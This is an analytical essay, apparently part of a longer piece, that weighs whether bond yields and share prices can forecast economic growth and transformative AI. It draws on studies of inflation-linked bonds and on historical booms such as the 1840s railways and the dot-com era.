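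Chow and colleagues compared the year-end yield on inflation-linked bonds with average GDP growth over the years the bonds covered. Their data start in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. At horizons of 10, 15 and 20 years, higher yields tended to come before faster growth. They believe nobody had shown this before because inflation-linked bonds are fairly new.

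The essay gives two predictions from a straight line fitted to the data. The US ten-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 predicts growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, and the British yield of −0.2% predicts 0.7%. The line that passes through both is roughly

growth = 0.9% + 1.06 × real yield

so an extra point of yield has gone with about an extra point of growth. The same line turns the US ten-year yield of 2.95% in early December 2026 into a forecast of about 4% growth a year until 2036, twice what the Congressional Budget Office expects. Chow and colleagues say that reading predictions off the line takes it "far too seriously", and this one suggests they are right.

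The main weakness is that the periods overlap. The decades that began at the end of 2005 and the end of 2006 share nine of their ten years, so they are nearly the same observation. The start dates above give a rough idea of how much independent evidence there is.

| Horizon | Countries with data | Yearly data points | Periods that don't overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 | 82 | 10 |
| 15 years | 2 | 32 | 3 |
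| 20 years | 2 | 21 | 2 |

Even these counts are too high, since growth in the four countries moves together and all four went through the 2008 financial crisis. Yields and growth in rich countries also both gradually fell over these decades, while populations aged and retirements lengthened. Two series that trend in the same direction will look closely related whether or not one affects the other.

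Chow and colleagues admit all of this and did no formal tests on the charts. (The November 2023 draft of their paper has the placeholders X, Y and Z instead of the numbers of data points.) They argue that growth of 30% a year would be large enough to outweigh slower influences such as ageing. This theoretical argument is plausible, but the charts can't confirm it.

### Forecasters in 89 countries

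The 2023 paper also examines whether yields are higher when professional forecasters expect faster growth. This tests whether interest rates reflect expectations, even if those expectations turn out to be wrong.

Chow and colleagues used ten-year forecasts from the survey firm Consensus Economics for 89 countries over about thirty years. They measured real interest rates from the yields on inflation-linked bonds in countries that have them. For other countries, they subtracted forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds. They also subtracted an estimate of the risk that a government would default, based on the price of default insurance.

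The table shows how much higher the real rate was for each extra percentage point of expected growth. Each range covers GDP forecasts and consumption forecasts.

| What the regression compares | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 to 0.65 points | 0.19 points | 1% to 27% |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 1% to 6% |
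| Changes over two years | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.33 | 1% to 5% |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 3% to 10% |

All sixteen estimates are positive, and nearly all are statistically significant at the 5% level. This is decent evidence that expected growth pushes real rates up, as the Ramsey rule predicts. But even over five years, when short-lived noise should matter least, growth expectations accounted for at most 10% of the change in real rates.

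The levels are also odd. In the first row, the fitted real rate for a country with no expected growth is about −2%, but under the Ramsey rule it would equal ρ, which should be positive. Chow and colleagues attribute this to imprecise adjustments for default risk and trust the changes more.

The main results on changes exclude cases where expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, or real rates moved by more than three points. Including these cases leaves the signs the same and most of the results significant. Excluding them makes sense as a way to remove bad data, but they are also the cases most like the arrival of an AI boom.

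Neither test shows that growth expectations *cause* higher rates, since something else could move both. Chow and colleagues planned to test for causation using patents. Kogan and colleagues had already estimated the value of individual patents from the rise in the inventing company's share price when the news came out. A cluster of valuable patents should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to monetary policy or deficits, so a later rise in real rates would be much better evidence of causation. Chow and colleagues report this result in the introduction to their 2023 draft, but the section meant to present it contains only a one-sentence summary and the words "In progress".

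The paper's December 2024 abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), still claims a causal effect but bases the claim on cross-country data on rates and expectations and does not mention patents. Andrews and Farboodi, who cite the June 2026 version, describe the finding more cautiously as a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth.

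### Studies that find little or no link

Economists who look further back mostly find a weaker relationship between growth and interest rates. In *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate* (2015), Hamilton, Harris and colleagues assembled annual interest rates for 17 countries, some from as early as 1800. They found some evidence that real rates are higher when trend growth is faster, but the result depended on which countries and years they included, and even the positive correlations were modest. They think changes in financial regulation, inflation, asset bubbles and people's patience have usually mattered more.

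Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements reached a similar conclusion in 2017 with data for 19 countries since 1870. Growth and demographics seemed to explain real rates fairly well after 1980, but not over the longer period, when changes in the monetary system fitted better. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024) used data going back to the fourteenth century and found that long-term real rates have been falling for about five hundred years, a decline that productivity growth does not convincingly explain. As rates fell over those centuries, growth per person rose from almost nothing to between 1% and 2% a year.

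Lunsford and West (2018), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates*, report the result that is hardest to reconcile with the 2023 argument. They compared American real rates from 1890 to 2016 with more than thirty possible influences, using ten-year averages and a related method that filters out short-term movements. GDP growth had almost no relationship with real rates over the whole period, though the expected positive relationship appears after 1950. Growth in total factor productivity was negatively correlated with real rates in all six of their estimates. From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, for example, productivity growth rose while real rates fell.

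Real rates did move with growth in the number of hours Americans worked. That is a problem because the Ramsey rule concerns growth per person, and an AI boom would consist almost entirely of higher productivity. Chow and colleagues compared yields with total GDP growth in their charts, so part of the correlation they found could come from population growth.

Lunsford and West also have very little data, because their 127 years contain only 12 separate decades. They call a result significant if it passes a 68% confidence test, which is much easier to pass than the usual 95% test. They offer no explanation for the negative correlation, which they also report in the journal version, *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates* (2019).

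#### Why the measures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how economists estimate expected inflation for years before inflation-linked bonds existed. Most use a formula that extrapolates recent inflation. Chow and colleagues give an example from September 2023, when American inflation had been 3.7% over the previous year but was falling fast. They say such a formula would have predicted another 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The estimated real rate would therefore have been one percentage point too low.

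Wars make the errors in measuring real interest rates much larger. In Lunsford and West's data, American inflation jumped from 1% in 1914 to 20% in 1917. Their formula then gives a very negative real rate, as if lenders had expected prices to keep rising that quickly. But wartime errors can't explain the whole result, because the relationship between productivity and real rates also has the wrong sign in their data after 1950.

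The studies also use different interest rates. Hamilton and colleagues and Lunsford and West mostly use rates on loans of a few months or less, which central banks largely control. Monetary policy can hide the long-run relationship between interest rates and growth. Averaging over ten years should remove much of its effect, though perhaps not all of it when a policy lasts for decades.

Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing avoid this problem by using long-term rates. Chow and colleagues also object to the historical data because lending to kings was risky. Estimated real rates rose sharply during the Napoleonic wars, probably because lenders feared default. If governments have become safer borrowers over five centuries, that could have lowered rates even while growth was pushing them up.

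One side has fairly clean measurements from a single era, while the other has poor measurements from many eras. The link is probably real but, at the growth rates seen so far, too weak to forecast whether a rich country will grow by 2% or 3% a year.

### What US bonds implied in 2000

The American technology boom at the turn of the century is the best test of how the inflation-linked bond market prices such a boom. In January 2000, two months before technology shares peaked, the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) at a real yield of about 4.3%. Yields on longer TIPS were similar.

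With ρ of 1% and σ of 1, a yield of 4.3% implies that consumption per person will grow by 3.3% a year, which would make Americans 91% richer after twenty years. Output per person actually grew by about 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2020, which made them 22% richer. Ending the comparison in 2019, before the pandemic, raises the annual growth rate only to 1.2%.

| How one reads the 4.3% yield | Implied growth per year | Actual growth per year |
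|---|---|---|
| Ramsey rule, σ = 1 | 3.3% per person | 1.0% per person over 20 years |
| The same, less one point for risk and illiquidity | 2.3% per person | 1.0% per person over 20 years |
| Ramsey rule, σ = 2 | 1.7% per person | 1.0% per person over 20 years |
| Line fitted to the four countries | 5.5% in total | 1.8% in total over 10 years |

The second row may be the fairest, because TIPS were only three years old and hard to trade, so buyers probably wanted extra yield. Even so, its implied growth is more than double what followed. A forecast that ignored bonds and extended the 1980 to 2000 rate of growth per person, a little over 2% a year, would have been about as accurate as the second row and more accurate than the first.

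A higher σ seems to make the bond market's forecast in the third row more accurate, but it fails elsewhere. At the end of 2012 the ten-year TIPS yield was about −0.7%. With σ of 2, that implies consumption per person falling by almost 1% a year, but US output grew by about 2.3% a year over the next decade. The yield was five percentage points lower than in early 2000, yet the growth that followed was half a point faster. The two most extreme US yields of the period therefore point in the wrong direction, so most of the pattern in the four-country charts must come from the other three countries or from differences between countries.

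The yield in 2000 was probably high partly because many people expected the technology boom to last. Forecasters had only recently stopped underestimating productivity growth, and investors had read the same reports. A bond price combines many people's opinions, which helps cancel out unrelated mistakes but does little to correct a mistake that most of them share.

Bond investors have also made some accurate forecasts. Hamilton and colleagues report that in February 2015 bond prices implied the Federal Reserve's policy rate would peak below 2.5%, while Fed officials' projections put its long-run level at about 3.75%. The Fed stopped raising rates in December 2018 with a target range of 2.25% to 2.5%. But this forecast covered only the next few years of monetary policy, and by 2023 the rate was above 5%.

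### British railway shares in the 1840s

Share price data cover earlier technological revolutions than data on inflation-linked bonds do. By 1843 British railways had been carrying passengers between cities for more than a decade, and the best lines paid shareholders about 10% a year on their original investment. Over the next two and a half years railway share prices roughly doubled. Promoters proposed hundreds of new lines, and in 1846 alone Parliament authorised about 4,500 miles of track, more than twice as much as existed in 1843.

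The prices required only modest growth. Suppose a £100 share paid £10 a year and sold for £250, a dividend yield of 4%. Under the constant-growth formula, investors who wanted a 5% return needed dividends to rise by only 1% a year. If the dividend instead fell to £5 and stayed there, the share would be worth £100, a loss of 60%.

This is roughly what happened. New lines competed with the old ones for traffic, construction cost more than planned, and dividends fell by more than half. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. Many buyers had paid only a first instalment on their shares and had to pay the rest while prices were falling.

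Gareth Campbell, a financial historian, argues in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012) that investors priced the next few years of dividends quite accurately but missed the decline that followed. If Campbell is right, the episode is a warning about long-range forecasts in particular, because prices that were reasonable over a short horizon turned out to be badly wrong over a longer one.

The railways themselves were a success. Investment in them reached about 7% of national income in 1847, and the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850. Passenger journeys more than doubled. In 1970 the economic historian Gary Hawke estimated that doing without railways in 1865 would have cost England and Wales between 6% and 11% of national income. Even 11% is only 0.3 percentage points of growth a year when spread over the 35 years since the first intercity line opened.

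British government bond yields in 1845 gave no sign of a boom. Consols, which paid interest forever, yielded about 3%. Prices were fairly stable over the long run, so the real rate was also roughly 3%, which implies growth per person of 2% a year with the usual values of ρ and σ. Actual growth over the next two decades was between 1% and 2%. Bond investors therefore predicted economic growth more accurately than shareholders predicted railway dividends, but perhaps only because growth changed little.

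### Internet shares in the 1990s

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked on 10 March 2000 and then fell by 78% in two and a half years. It did not close above that peak until 2015, without adjusting for inflation. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, though the company later became one of the world's largest. People who expected online shopping to become enormous were right, but those who bought Amazon's shares at their peak waited about a decade to get their money back.

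American share prices as a whole implied rapid growth in early 2000, when the S&P 500 paid dividends of about 1.2% of its price. Adding an equity premium of 3% to the real yield of 4.3% gives a discount rate of 7.3%. At that rate, dividends had to grow by about 6.1% a year after inflation, forever, to justify the price. With a premium of only 1%, they had to grow by 4.1%.

| 1999 to 2019, after inflation | Yearly rate |
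|---|---|
| Dividend growth that share prices implied, with a 3% premium | 6.1% |
| Dividend growth that share prices implied, with a 1% premium | 4.1% |
| Actual dividend growth | 4.2% |
| Actual return on the S&P 500, with dividends reinvested | 3.8% |
| US output growth | about 2% |

Dividends almost exactly matched the lower forecast. The prices of 2000 were therefore not absurd for an investor content with a tiny reward for taking risk. Most investors presumably wanted more, and they earned less than the 4.3% that TIPS would have paid with almost no risk.

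Companies' dividends also grew about twice as fast as the economy. Even an economist who had known in 2000 what dividends would be for the next twenty years would have greatly overestimated economic growth by assuming that the two would grow at the same rate.

The technology did raise productivity for a while, but growth in output per hour slowed again after 2005. Telecommunications companies had laid fibre-optic cable, much of which stayed unused for years, and several of them went bankrupt. The cheap capacity helped later internet companies. As with the railways, customers and later businesses received a good part of the gains that the first investors had paid for.

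### How rational investors can produce a boom and a crash

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which share prices rise and fall as if there had been a bubble, even though investors use all the information they have. A boom and crash in technology shares therefore does not by itself show that investors are irrational about new technology, or that share prices are a poor guide to its future.

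A new technology starts small, and nobody knows how productive it will be. If it fails, only a few companies lose money, so investors can spread the risk by owning many different shares and don't demand much extra return for bearing that risk. As good news arrives, expected profits rise and so do share prices.

If the good news continues, the technology spreads through the whole economy. Its failure would now make nearly everyone poorer at the same time, so owning many different shares no longer protects an investor. Investors therefore demand a higher return, which pushes down the share prices of both new and old companies. For example, a share that will pay a $1 dividend next year, with dividends growing by 3% a year, is worth $50 if investors want a 5% return. If they start to want 7%, it is worth $25, even though nobody has changed their forecast of dividends.

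Investors in the model can't predict the crash because they don't know in advance which technologies will succeed. Historians pick out the ones that did succeed and find that share prices rose and then fell each time.

In an earlier paper on the Nasdaq, Pástor and Veronesi showed that uncertainty about growth can itself raise share prices. Suppose dividends will grow by either 1% or 4% a year with equal odds, and investors require a 6% annual return. A share that pays $1 next year is then worth either $20 or $50, an average of $35. If dividends were certain to grow by 2.5%, the average of the two rates, the share would be worth about $29, so the uncertainty raises its price by over a fifth. As investors learn the true growth rate, most such shares lose value and a few gain a lot.

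Pástor and Veronesi tested their model on American railroads before the Civil War and on internet companies. They found that, as the model predicts, the new companies' shares became more exposed to market-wide risks. The model fits the British railway boom less well, because dividends there fell by more than half, which could lower share prices with little increase in the discount rate. The model probably explains part of each boom and crash. But it still weakens any growth forecast based on share prices, because prices can rise when uncertainty about a new technology increases and fall as the technology succeeds.

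### When existing companies lose

An expected technological revolution can even make the whole stock market fall. Jeremy Greenwood and Boyan Jovanovic argued in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (1999) that this happened in the 1970s. Intel introduced the microprocessor in 1971. American share prices fell by nearly half in 1973 and 1974, and the total value of listed companies stayed low relative to GDP for about a decade.

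In their account, investors realised that computers would eventually make many established companies' equipment and habits obsolete. The companies that would benefit did not exist yet or had not listed their shares (Microsoft listed in 1986 and Amazon in 1997). When the market recovered in the 1980s and 1990s, new companies accounted for most of the gain, while those listed in the late 1960s never regained their old value relative to GDP.

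The obvious rival explanation is the oil shock of October 1973, along with high inflation and a deep recession. Greenwood and Jovanovic's explanation requires investors in 1973 to have foreseen a productivity boom that would not show up in official statistics for more than twenty years. That much foresight is hard to reconcile with share prices in 2000. Their argument could still be right in a weaker form, in which investors expected established companies to do badly without knowing exactly why.

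The fall in share prices in 1974 may have reflected optimism about technology rather than pessimism. The index fell early and rose late, and neither move matched the timing of economic growth.

### Growth rates that no bond market has seen

None of this evidence covers explosive growth, or the real yields above 30% that would follow if investors confidently expected it. Chow and colleagues point out that the straight line they fitted may not hold for such a large change, and that it does not show how investors would treat a small chance of explosive growth.

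The record is more useful as a guide to how large the errors can be. In 2000, the simplest reading of US bonds overstated growth per person over the next twenty years by 2.3 percentage points. An equally large understatement could hide a widely expected return to post-war growth, but not a confident expectation of 30% growth, which would add about 28 points.

Most people who take explosive growth seriously are less certain than that, and for them the error matters a great deal. By the shortcut formula used earlier, a rise of 2.3 points in a 30-year yield corresponds to

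1 − e^(−30 × 0.023) = 50%

or an even chance of explosive growth or extinction within thirty years. A misreading as large as the one in 2000 could therefore conceal a 50% chance of transformative AI, or create the appearance of one where investors expected nothing. Comparing changes in yields instead of levels should reduce the error, but the five-point fall between 2000 and 2012 shows that changes can mislead too.

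The 2023 argument also requires investors to be right, not just that prices show what they believe, and the only earlier acceleration on a comparable scale gives little reason for confidence. British consols yielded about 3% in the 1750s and about 3% again in 1845. Between those dates, during much of the industrial revolution, growth per person rose from well under half a percent a year to more than 1%. Under the Ramsey rule, this would have raised yields by less than a percentage point, which wars and changes in default risk could easily have hidden. So it is impossible to tell from bond prices whether investors in the 1750s foresaw the change.
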